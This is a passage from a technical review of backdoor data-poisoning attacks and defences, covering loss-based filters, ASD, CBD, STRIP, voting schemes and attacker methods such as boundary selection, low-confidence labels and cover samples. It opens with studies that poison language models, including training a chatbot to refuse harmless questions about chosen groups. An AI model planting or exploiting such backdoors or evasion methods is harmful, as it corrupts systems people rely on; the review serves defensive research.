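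In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) later tested the filter against an attack that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples.

| Test | Epochs of fine-tuning before measuring the loss | Data discarded | Poison caught |
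|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 0 | 22.4% | 50% |
| Wan and colleagues | 2 | 6.3% | 50% |
| Wan and colleagues | 6 | 53.2% | 50% |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | 6 | 50% | 48% |

Al Mamun and colleagues conjecture that the model could already refuse requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so the model only had to extend that response to a new topic, which is easier than learning a new kind of answer. If so, the poisoned examples would never have had an especially high loss. The clean data may also have helped, because the standard training mix in these experiments included 300 examples meant to teach the model to refuse harmful instructions.

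The choice of checkpoint could also explain this result. Al Mamun and colleagues measured the loss after six epochs. In the 2023 experiment, the filter also did no better than chance after six epochs, even though the poison had high losses earlier in training. Measuring the loss after one or two epochs as well would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Measuring loss early in training can also fail, as Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Their attack hides a backdoor in training data that also improves a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data. They tested the filter on three sets of poisoned data: multiple-choice questions, tweets labelled by sentiment, and harmless requests about sensitive subjects. All the poisoned examples had wrong answers, and they measured the loss after two epochs, as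 in the successful 2023 test.

They scored the ranking by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The filter scored 0.029 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 on the other two sets. On those two, almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a defender who discarded the highest-loss examples first would have thrown away almost all the clean examples before reaching any poison.

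Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for low loss might have caught these examples. In each set, the poison followed one simple rule, such as always answering "negative" or always refusing, which probably made it quick to learn, much as the coordinated spam emails were easy to fit as a group. The experiments differ in their models, data and triggers, so it isn't clear why the 2023 poison was so much slower to learn. But a defender can't assume that two epochs is the right time to measure loss just because it worked once.

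### Separating poison from hard clean samples

A defender can avoid some of this dependence on timing by not training on suspicious labels. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence based on this idea. The defence, called ASD, divides the training set into a clean pool and a polluted pool, and revises the division after every epoch. The model learns from the images and labels in the clean pool, but only from the images in the polluted pool. As long as a poisoned horse image stays in the polluted pool, the model doesn't learn to label it a dog, so the image's loss stays high.

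ASD starts with ten trusted images per class in the clean pool and everything else in the polluted pool. For the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, it slowly adds the lowest-loss images of each class to the clean pool. Growing the pool too fast can let in many poisoned images and make the defence fail. For the next 30 epochs, ASD fills the clean pool with the lowest-loss half of the whole dataset.

By then, the model has losses near zero on most clean images and high losses on the poison. It also has high losses on some clean images that are hard to classify and whose labels it hasn't been using, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish them from poison. If ASD left these clean images in the polluted pool permanently, clean accuracy would reach only about 80%, compared with about 94% for an undefended model.

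In the last 30 epochs, Gao and colleagues therefore compare how fast the losses fall. They make a temporary copy of the model and train the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset, with all its labels. For each image they then calculate

$$\text{drop} = \text{loss under the model} - \text{loss under the copy}.$$

Suppose the odd-angled truck and the poisoned horse both have a loss of 4.0. After the trial epoch, the truck's loss might be 3.4 and the horse's 0.1, giving drops of 0.6 and 3.9. The horse's loss falls further because hundreds of other images share its trigger and false label, so the copy learns them together, while few other images help it learn the truck. ASD moves the images with the smallest drops into the clean pool and discards the copy, so the backdoor the copy learned does not reach the real model.

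Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD lowered the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.3%. ABL, with its settings tuned separately for each attack, lowered the success rate to 2.1% but also lowered accuracy to 88.7%. ASD took about three times as long to run as ABL.

The trusted images are a possible weak point. ASD still worked when up to three of the 100 were poisoned, but two of the four attacks tested succeeded almost every time when four images were poisoned. Gao and colleagues also started ASD with 100 clean images from ImageNet instead of trusted images from the dataset itself, and the attacks then succeeded less than 4% of the time.

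ASD can also lower accuracy when none of the data is poisoned. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, note that defences of this kind always treat part of the dataset as poisoned, even if all of it is clean. In their tests on unpoisoned data, ASD lowered accuracy from 91.19% to 85.96% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.33% to 96.12% on road signs. They used a smaller network on CIFAR-10 than Gao and colleagues did, and under the BadNets attack ASD lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 in the original test.

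ASD combines the two opposite assumptions about how models learn poison. The first is that poison has a high loss while the model trains without its label, and the second is that the copy learns it quickly once it trains with that label. Poison that is still hard to learn in the trial epoch breaks the second assumption. If the horse's loss fell only from 4.0 to 3.5, its drop would be smaller than the truck's, and ASD would move the horse into the clean pool and start training on its false label.

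Gao and colleagues tested an attack designed to do this. They used a clean surrogate model to adjust the trigger so that the losses of poisoned and clean samples would fall at similar rates. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD. They suspect that the adjusted trigger did not transfer well from the surrogate to the defended model. If so, the poison may not have been slow to learn during the trial epoch, and the result is only weak evidence of how ASD handles slow-to-learn poison.

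*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found no consistent evidence that backdoor features are easier to learn than clean ones, and criticised ABL for assuming they are. ASD relies on a weaker assumption than ABL does. It only requires that a model which already classifies most of the easier clean images correctly learns the poison faster than the hardest clean images.

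## Filters that look for disagreement or uncertainty

ASD finds poison partly by comparing a model with a temporary copy of itself. Other defences compare several separately trained models, or compare one model's outputs before and after the defender alters the input. Such comparisons seem well suited to detecting hard-to-learn poison, because some models will have learned it and others won't.

### Votes by models that haven't seen the example

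In majority-vote filtering, the defender splits the dataset into parts, trains one model on each part, and uses each model to label the examples it was not trained on. The defender removes an example if more than half of these labels differ from its recorded label.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) describes a method that uses probabilities instead of votes, again from models that did not train on the example. Each class has its own threshold, the average probability the models give to that class on examples labelled with it. If an image labelled "dog" gets a probability for "horse" above the "horse" threshold, it counts as a likely mislabelled horse. The method uses these counts to estimate how often each true class carries each wrong label, and so how many examples to remove. It found several label errors in MNIST, which people had presumed to be error-free.

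The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every horse is equally likely to be labelled "dog". Careless annotation may roughly fit this assumption, but a backdoor attack doesn't, because horses with the trigger always get the label "dog" and other horses almost never do. A clean-label attack has no wrong labels to find.

Voting can also fail against backdoors because each model may see enough poisoned images to learn the trigger. If an attacker poisons 500 of 50,000 images and the defender splits the data into six parts, each model trains on about 83 poisoned images, and some attacks need only 50 or 100. A model that has learned the trigger will give other poisoned images the attacker's label. Because this matches their recorded label, the model votes to keep them. Voting therefore works best against falsely labelled poison that the models have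 failed to learn, the kind ABL tends to miss.

### What a stricter vote costs

With six parts, each image gets one vote from each of the five models that did not train on it. The invented numbers below are for an attack that the models have only partly learned.

| Votes against the label needed for removal | Poisoned images removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Extra clean images lost per extra poisoned image removed |
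|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 420 | 700 | 9 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 | 1,800 | 9 |
| 3 | 350 | 150 | 3,600 | 12 |
| 2 | 440 | 60 | 6,500 | 32 |
| 1 | 480 | 20 | 11,500 | 125 |

A majority vote leaves 150 poisoned images, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. If the defender lowers the threshold to two votes, the filter removes 90 more poisoned images but also 2,900 more clean ones. With a threshold of one vote, it removes almost a quarter of the clean data and still leaves 20 poisoned images.

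In this example, only 3% of the images with exactly two votes against them are poisoned, and only about 10% of those with all five votes against them are. Poisoned images are rare, so even when the models misclassify only a modest share of the clean images, those easily outnumber the poisoned ones.

Real datasets contain many clean images that would split a vote. In Feldman and Zhang's study, about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, which means that a model that hasn't trained on such an image gets it wrong at least 30% of the time. If five such models make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one vote against the image is at least 83%, and the chance of three or more is at least 16%. Many of these images are rare but correct examples that a model needs.

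Models with the same design and similar training data don't make mistakes independently. If each of five models has a 30% chance of misclassifying an image and they all fail together, a majority will reject the label 30% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. Levine and Feizi (2020) found in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that giving each model a different random seed made the models' outputs less correlated and their combined answer more accurate. But different seeds won't help much if every model has learned the same trigger.

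*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses a vote to identify poisoned classes before searching for individual poisoned images. Several small models each search for triggers, and the defender treats a class as poisoned only if enough of them, for example at least half, find one there.

### Two networks that train together

Co-teaching was designed for datasets with many wrong labels. The method, described in *Co-teaching* (2018), trains two networks at the same time. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. According to *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025), low-loss examples are more likely to have correct labels, so each network reduces the influence of wrong labels on the other.

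The score is again the loss, and a high loss excludes an example from the current update without removing it from the dataset. Mislabelled poison that both networks learn late would be left out for most of training, while poison that they learn early would pass from one network to the other. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) states that the networks must be reliable enough for their low-loss examples to be clean.

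A later version of the method, from *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019), trains the two networks only on examples where their predictions differ, again choosing those with a low loss. This keeps the networks from becoming too similar. A poisoned sample they disagree on could therefore be used for training while an easy clean one is left out.

### A weak model and a strong one

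Causal Backdoor Defense, or CBD, uses two models with different roles. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, first train a weak model on the whole dataset for only about five epochs. They expect it to learn the backdoor but not much of the ordinary task. They then freeze it and train a second model, the one they intend to use, with a weight on each example's loss:

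$$w = \frac{\ell_{\text{weak}}}{\ell_{\text{weak}} + \ell_{\text{strong}}}$$

Here ℓ is each model's loss on the example. When the second model starts training, its loss on an image from a ten-class dataset is about 2.30. If the weak model has learned a poisoned image and has a loss of 0.05 on it, the weight is 0.02, so the image has almost no effect. A hard clean image with a loss of 2.50 under the weak model gets a weight of 0.52. A poisoned image that the weak model hasn't learned might have a loss of 3.50 and a weight of 0.60, so the second model would train on it more heavily than on the hard clean image.

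CBD also discourages the second model from relying on the same features as the weak one. A small extra network is trained to tell whether two internal representations, one from each model, come from the same image, while the second model is trained to prevent it from telling. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weak model may also have learned useful features, which the second model would then lose.

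In the original test on CIFAR-10, with six attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, CBD lowered the average attack success rate from 99.65% to 1.60% and raised average clean accuracy from 85.14% to 87.00%. Training took 11% to 14% longer than usual. The most successful attack against CBD was WaNet, at 4.24%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its subtle warping is harder for the weak model to learn.

The 2025 re-test by Alex and colleagues was much less favourable to CBD. On CIFAR-10, CBD held average attack success to 9.68%, the lowest of the eight existing defences tested, but clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 70.20%. On road signs, average accuracy fell from 97.63% to 37.39%. In one road-sign run, attack success was 0.04%, but accuracy was only 7.38%, so the low attack success rate is no evidence of a useful defence.

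Alex and colleagues also combined all their attacks in one dataset. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the striped SIG attack succeeded 98.33% of the time with CBD, compared with 56.51% without any defence. They argue that when a model doesn't learn every backdoor early, CBD must either miss some backdoors or suppress useful features that the weak model has learned.

The results for Narcissus, which models learn slowly at first, fit this explanation. Of the seven attacks tested separately on CIFAR-10, it had the highest success rate against CBD (23.08%) and left the model with the lowest clean accuracy (56.85%). But the re-test also used a much larger network than the original test. A larger network may learn more of the ordinary task in a few epochs, which would give the second model more useful features to avoid. Alex and colleagues tried reducing the influence of the weighted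 loss but found no setting that gave a good balance.

A related method measures uncertainty with a single model. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) builds on the observation that models usually learn poison fast and become confident about it. The method sums the model's uncertainty about each example across epochs and uses the totals to choose a smaller training set that favours the ordinary task. Poison that keeps the model uncertain for many epochs would look like informative data by this measure.

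### Altering the input

A defender with only one model can test how its predictions change when an image is altered. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the image with 100 clean ones, one at a time. Predictions for a clean picture of a horse should vary, because each blend hides different parts of the horse. If the picture carries a strong trigger, the model should keep predicting the attacker's label, such as "dog", whichever image is blended in.

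STRIP measures this variation by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. For *N* blended copies, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i},$$

where *p* with the subscripts *n* and *i* is the probability that the model gives to class *i* on copy *n*. A low score triggers the alarm. The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, for example at the level that would wrongly flag 1% of them. At that level, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square trigger and no triggered inputs in the four other tests, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 and road signs.

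STRIP was designed to check inputs to a model already in use, but a defender could score training images in the same way. In one experiment, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed had also failed to make the model give the attacker's answer. Such misses are harmless at run time, but missing hard-to-learn poison in a training set can do harm, because a sample that has no effect on the current model may still help teach the backdoor to the next one.

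Gao, Xu and colleagues concluded that STRIP also can't reliably detect triggers that work only on some classes unless it has known poisoned examples to set the threshold, because the model's answer no longer depends on the trigger alone. The trigger they built succeeded 98.20% of the time on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but much less often on two of the others.

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, look for the opposite sign. They train a model on the poisoned dataset for a few epochs, then rotate and warp each image and measure how far its internal representation moves:

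$$\Delta(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(\tau(x)) \rVert^2,$$

where *f* is the part of the model that computes the representation and *τ* is the alteration. They treat the 5% of images that move most as poisoned and the 20% that move least as clean.

The two methods can both work because they alter different things. Blending usually leaves the trigger recognisable, so the model's prediction stays the same. Rotation and warping can spoil the trigger, so the model treats a poisoned horse image more like the other horse images. Both methods need a model that relies on the trigger. If the model hasn't learned the trigger yet, it should respond to a poisoned image much as it does to a clean one.

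In the original test, Chen, Wu and Wang used the two groups to make the model unlearn the suspected poison and relearn the probable clean data. At a 10% poisoning rate, average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.29% to 0.31%. Alex and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same approach, as the table shows.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Average attack success without and with the defence | Average clean accuracy without and with the defence |
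|---|---|---|
| CBD, Zhang and colleagues, six attacks | 99.65% → 1.60% | 85.14% → 87.00% |
| CBD, Alex and colleagues, seven attacks | 79.20% → 9.68% | 91.89% → 70.20% |
| Rotation and warping, Chen, Wu and Wang, seven attacks | 97.29% → 0.31% | 92.46% → 92.42% |
| Rotation and warping, Alex and colleagues, seven attacks | 79.20% → 81.99% | 91.89% → 92.09% |

The poisoning rate may explain part of the difference. At a 10% rate, all 2,500 images in the suspect group can be poisoned. Most attacks in the re-test poisoned 1% of the data, or 500 images, so a suspect group of the same size would contain at least 2,000 clean images. Alex and colleagues also report that the measure is very sensitive to training details.

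### Attackers who know about the filter

The designers of CBD and STRIP each tested an attack aimed at their own defence. For CBD, Zhang and colleagues modified BadNets by adding faint noise to the poisoned images to make them slower to learn, so that the weak model would miss them. This attack succeeded 99.62% of the time without a defence. Against CBD it succeeded 4.31% of the time, compared with 1.06% for ordinary BadNets. Zhang and colleagues think the noise probably lost its effect when training restarted from new random parameters. If so, this test, like the similar one of ASD, may not have used poison that was slow to learn.

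Gao, Xu and colleagues tested STRIP against a model trained on poisoned data to give random answers to blended images containing the trigger. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and the entropy of triggered images overlapped with that of clean ones. But the entropy of clean images also rose to more than 3.0 out of a possible 3.32, which would alert a defender who knew what values to expect.

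Both tests are several years old. No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of a committee or two-network filter against poison designed to evade it. Recent work on other defences does discuss such attackers:

- *SAGE* (2026), which removes images that resemble verified poisoned examples, notes that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, and leaves the experiment to future work.
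- *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) includes an adaptive poisoning test, but for a method that judges whole models instead of training examples.
- *TraceGuard* (2026), which looks for agreement between several rankings of the data, points out that adaptive attacks have repeatedly reduced the differences that filters rely on without becoming less successful.

The good results for disagreement-based filters therefore come mostly from attacks that weren't trying to cause or avoid disagreement.

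### Partition voting

Models can also vote on the final answer, which limits the damage from poison without finding it. Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation. It has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*.
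2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all *k* models and return the class with the most votes.

Because of the fixed rule, adding or deleting a training example affects only one part and can change only one model's vote. It doesn't matter how the example looks or how quickly the model learns it. The attacker gains most when a model switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. If the leading class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer is therefore safe against

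$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or deleted examples, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for "truck", 80 for "car" and the rest for other classes. The gap is 70, so the attacker has to switch 35 votes from "truck" to "car" to reach a tie at 115 each. The answer stays "truck" with up to 35 added examples if ties go to "truck", and up to 34 if they go to "car". If the vote were 110 to 100, these limits would be 5 and 4.

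These figures are for examples that the attacker adds or deletes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes the original from one part and may put the new version in another. The 150–80 vote therefore tolerates only 17 altered examples, and the 110–100 vote only 2.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool the models if the training data were clean. The guarantee then depends on the gap for the input with the trigger on it.

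Protection lowers accuracy, because using more models leaves less training data for each. The table below shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of images that can be added to or deleted from the training set with half of all test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Number of models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
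|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | About 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | About 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, as accuracy is below 50% |

Narcissus poisons only 25 CIFAR-10 images, but that counts as 50 changes, well above the guaranteed nine. The vote might still resist the attack, since the guarantee assumes that every change flips a vote in the worst possible way, but the theorem doesn't ensure that it will. The method did far better on handwritten digits, where 1,200 models together reached 95.85% accuracy and tolerated 448 changes for half of the test images.

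The results also improve if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.02% accuracy and, for half of the test images, tolerated 392 changed training labels. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds a trigger to training images.

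*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, assigned in a planned way. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best learning method needs *n* examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with *N* training examples can tolerate much more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting built on that learning method comes within a constant factor of the limit.

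Hard test inputs have the weakest guarantee, because they split the vote even when all the data is clean. Inputs from rare subgroups should be especially vulnerable. If only two training images show trucks from an odd angle, at most two of the 50 models will have trained on one, and the others may vote for another class. An attacker who can choose the target has a reason to pick such inputs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that ordinary models are also harder to poison on inputs they classify confidently during clean training, with average attack success on those inputs as low as 47.28% for some target classes.

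## How poisoned samples are made harder to learn

An attacker chooses which training examples to alter and how to label them, and several published attacks use these choices to make the poison stronger or harder to find. Altering a picture that is hard to classify does not necessarily produce a poisoned sample that is hard to learn. The trigger reliably predicts the label, so the model may learn the trigger within a few epochs even if it fails to recognise the picture.

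Making poisoned samples slower to learn hides them from filters that flag low losses, and moving them closer to clean data hides them from filters that flag outliers. Some changes do neither and only make the attack succeed more often.

| Change | How fast models learn the poison | Distance from clean data | Success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the original content hard to classify | No sign of slower learning | Still far away | Higher |
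| Choosing images near the decision boundary | Not measured directly | Closer | Slightly lower |
| Giving poison less certain labels | Not measured directly | Closer | Similar, unless the label is very uncertain |
| Adding cover samples | Slower | Closer | Lower |

### Making the original content hard to classify

In a clean-label attack, a picture of a dog might carry both the trigger and the label "dog". The model can fit that label from the dog alone, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call such attacks inefficient for this reason in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*.

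The label-consistent attack, which Turner and colleagues published in 2019, makes the dog in a poisoned image harder for the model to recognise. *HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that adds adversarial noise, small changes calculated to make a model misclassify an image. A person still sees a dog and finds the label correct, but the model can fit the label more easily by using the trigger.

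Attackers can get a similar effect by choosing images that are already difficult. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reviews work that selects images by their loss or forgetting events, and reports that this strengthens clean-label attacks. In text classification, one strategy in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) selects texts that a surrogate model only just classifies correctly. The idea is that the model will treat the trigger as the feature that determines such a text's class.

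All of this pushes the model towards learning the trigger, so it should not make the poison slow to learn. The results in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) are consistent with this. With 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the label-consistent attack succeeded 90.3% of the time without a defence but only 0.8% of the time against ABL, which isolates the samples with the lowest losses and unlearns them. ABL should have done worse if the attack had slowed learning.

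That test has two complications. The victim fine-tuned a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. He et al. also write that they took the poisoned images from the class the attacker wants misclassified, whereas a label-consistent attack normally alters images of the target class.

Poisoned samples with correct labels can still differ from clean data inside the model. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 images with a label-consistent attack that succeeded 93.6% of the time. SPECTRE, a filter for outliers among the model's internal representations, removed all 150.

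### Choosing samples near the decision boundary

Most attacks choose the images to poison at random. He et al. plotted the internal representations of backdoored models and found that randomly chosen samples, once poisoned, formed a cluster apart from the clean images of the target class. Most of these samples were typical of their original class, and the more typical an image was, the farther it tended to be from the target class after poisoning.

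He et al. leave the trigger unchanged but choose images near the decision boundary, where a model gives almost the same probability to the true class and the attacker's target class. For example, the model might give an image of a horse a probability of 0.45 for "horse" and 0.40 for "dog", the target class. The attacker gets these probabilities from a surrogate model trained on clean data, so the attack requires clean data but no access to the victim's model.

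The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the images, or 100, poisoned, and each test was run five times. The surrogate was a ResNet-18, and the victim trained either a ResNet-18 or a VGG16. The table compares random selection with boundary selection.

| Attack and victim's network | No defence | ABL | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-18 | 99.9% → 93.6% | 16.8% → 31.3% | 0.4% → 23.7% |
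| Blended pattern, ResNet-18 | 89.7% → 86.5% | 57.2% → 65.7% | 54.7% → 60.6% |
| Patch, VGG16 | 99.7% → 94.5% | 14.2% → 23.6% | 0.8% → 15.7% |
| Blended pattern, VGG16 | 81.6% → 78.3% | 55.1% → 56.2% | 49.1% → 56.9% |

Boundary selection clearly helped the patch attack, whose gain of 14.5 points against ABL on ResNet-18 is about four times the combined standard error. The blended attack's gain of 8.5 points is only about twice the error, and its gain of 1.1 points on VGG16 could easily be chance. The patch attack's result against STRIP is also inexact, because the paper reports both 23.7% and, in a fuller table, 26.2%.

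ABL still stopped the patch attack about two thirds of the time. The blended attack evaded ABL more than half of the time even when the images to poison were chosen at random, so most of its success against ABL at this poisoning rate did not depend on which images the attacker chose.

Boundary selection didn't help against every defence. After filtering with SCAn, another method that uses internal representations, the blended attack on ResNet-18 succeeded 84.4% of the time with randomly chosen images and 78.3% with boundary images.

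He and colleagues also compared their method with selection by forgetting events, which is meant to make poison more effective. Without a defence, selection by forgetting events raised the blended attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 89.7% to 93.1%. Against ABL, the success rate was 55.1%, no better than with random images. Choosing images that strengthen an attack therefore doesn't necessarily help it evade a filter.

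An attacker who controls only part of the dataset has fewer boundary images to choose from. When He and colleagues let the attacker use 10% of CIFAR-10 and poison a tenth of that, boundary selection raised the patch attack's success against STRIP from 1.5% to 13.2%. When the attacker had access to 1% of the dataset and poisoned 50 images, boundary selection raised success from 0.5% to 7.2%. The second attacker had fewer images to choose from and also poisoned fewer, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

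The label-consistent attack showed the same pattern, with larger gains. Against ABL, boundary selection raised the attack's success rate from 0.8% to 12.1% on ResNet-18 and from 1.5% to 12.6% on VGG16. Without a defense, it lowered the success rate by three to five percentage points.

All of these results measure attack success after a defence, so they don't show when the model learned the poison. A boundary image already looks partly like the target class, so the model can fit the false label while relying less on the trigger. That might delay learning of the trigger, but it might also give the image a low loss early in training, which would make ABL more likely to isolate it. Comparing loss trajectories for random and boundary images would show which effect is larger.

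### The geometry of stealth and strength

He and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the undefended success rate is lower. Each image is a point on a plane, and two classes fill two discs of equal radius *r*. A linear support vector machine separates the classes with the line that leaves the widest gap between them. The attacker takes one point from the original class, adds a trigger that moves it a fixed distance, and relabels it as the target class.

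They measure how much the poisoned point stands out by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. With plenty of data, the squared distance approaches

$$d^2 = \frac{4\lVert \tilde{x} \rVert^2}{r^2},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the position of the poisoned point measured from the centre of the target class. A point closer to that centre is harder to spot.

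The attack's success rises with

$$\epsilon\cos\theta - \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}-\mu_1 \rVert + r}{2}.$$

Here *ε* is the distance the trigger moves a point, *μ*₁ is the centre of the original class, and *θ* is the angle between the trigger's direction and the direction from *μ*₁ to the poisoned point. The fraction gives the position of the new boundary, halfway between the edge of the original class and the poisoned point. A poisoned point closer to the original class shifts the boundary towards that class, so the trigger moves more images across it.

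Suppose both discs have radius 1, their centres are 4 apart, and the trigger moves every point 1.5 straight towards the target class. Clean points of the target class have a squared distance of at most 4.

| Point the attacker poisons | Squared distance from the target class | Original-class points that the trigger moves across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Edge nearest the target class | 9 | 34% |
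| Centre of the original class | 25 | 66% |
| Edge farthest from the target class | 49 | About 20% |

Moving the poison from the centre to the near edge makes it much less conspicuous but halves the attack's success. Poison at the far edge does badly on both measures. Even with the trigger, it stays inside its original class, so no straight line separates the two labels and the classifier treats the poisoned point as a mistake. The trade-off between stealth and success therefore applies only to poison that the classifier can fit. Where it could not fit typical images, boundary images can be more effective, as He and colleagues note.

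The model leaves out much of what happens in a deep network. He et al. argue that the model applies to any network with a fully connected last layer, since that layer is a linear classifier. But the layer separates internal representations, which change in response to the poison when the network is trained from scratch. The model also has only one poisoned point, while the experiments had 100 that could reinforce one another.

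The geometry also doesn't explain the results against ABL, because it describes the final boundary and the distance that an outlier filter would measure, not how the loss changes over training epochs. In the experiments, hiding the poisoned samples beyond a certain point weakened the attack. When He and colleagues restricted the patch attack to images even closer to the boundary, its success fell both with and without defences.

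*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) traces thousands of training trajectories and finds that the sparsely populated margin between classes shifts much more easily than their dense interiors. A few relabelled points in the margin can therefore move the boundary with little effect on the rest of the model. This suggests that boundary samples should make an attack stronger, but in tests by He and colleagues they lowered the attack's success rate every time when no defence was used. The results may not conflict, because the 2025 paper builds its whole attack around the margin, whereas He and colleagues changed only the choice of images.

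### Giving poison less certain labels

Models are usually certain about poisoned samples and uncertain about hard clean ones, as *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* points out. Ali and colleagues try to remove that difference by changing the label. Where an ordinary label gives "dog" a probability of 1, a low-confidence label might give it 0.4 and divide the rest equally among the other nine classes.

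Researchers added a three-neuron layer to a network so that they could plot its internal representations. With ordinary labels, the poisoned inputs moved farther from the clean ones with each epoch. With labels that had a confidence of 0.4, the two groups overlapped.

Ali and colleagues then poisoned 600 images in CIFAR-10, or 1.2%. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at confidence levels above 0.3, but much less often at 0.2. Low-confidence labels also helped the attack evade STRIP, because the model's answers to altered copies of a poisoned input varied much more. Its success against STRIP reached 99%.

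Low-confidence labels had mixed results against a defence that limits the size of each training update and adds noise to it. In a simple network trained on pictures of clothing, they raised the attack's success rate from 10–20% to about 63%. In a convolutional network, ordinary labels worked better. Ali and colleagues suggest that less certain labels cause smaller updates, which survive the size limit but are more easily lost in the noise.

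There is little evidence that these labels slow learning. Ali and colleagues found that models learned the backdoor faster than the ordinary task at several confidence levels. They compared the losses of individual poisoned and clean samples only for full-confidence labels, and the poisoned samples had lower losses within two epochs.

The labels would still affect a loss-based filter, for a reason unrelated to learning speed. With cross-entropy, a model that matches the example label perfectly has a loss of

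$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{9} \approx 1.99.$$

This loss is far above ABL's threshold of 0.5, so a filter that flags low losses should miss the sample even after the model has fully learned it. A filter that flags high losses late in training should find it easily, because most clean samples have losses near zero by then.

A defender may not need either filter. Many classification datasets record a single class for each example, so they cannot store a label of 0.4. In datasets that do store probabilities, the defender can look for unusual ones, or replace each label with its most probable class, which would turn the poisoned samples back into ordinary poison.

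### Adding cover samples

Qi and colleagues put the trigger on a set of images from all classes, give some of them the target label, and leave the correct labels on the rest, which serve as cover samples. If the target label is "dog", the model can no longer fit the data with the simple rule that the trigger means "dog", because some horses with the trigger are still labelled "horse". It also has to use the rest of the image, which mixes the features of the trigger with those of ordinary content.

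The cover samples also weaken the attack. Qi and colleagues compensate by using a stronger trigger at test time than during training, and by varying the trigger between training images. They measured the trade-off with a blended trigger and 150 falsely labelled images in CIFAR-10.

| Cover samples | Success without a defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
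| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

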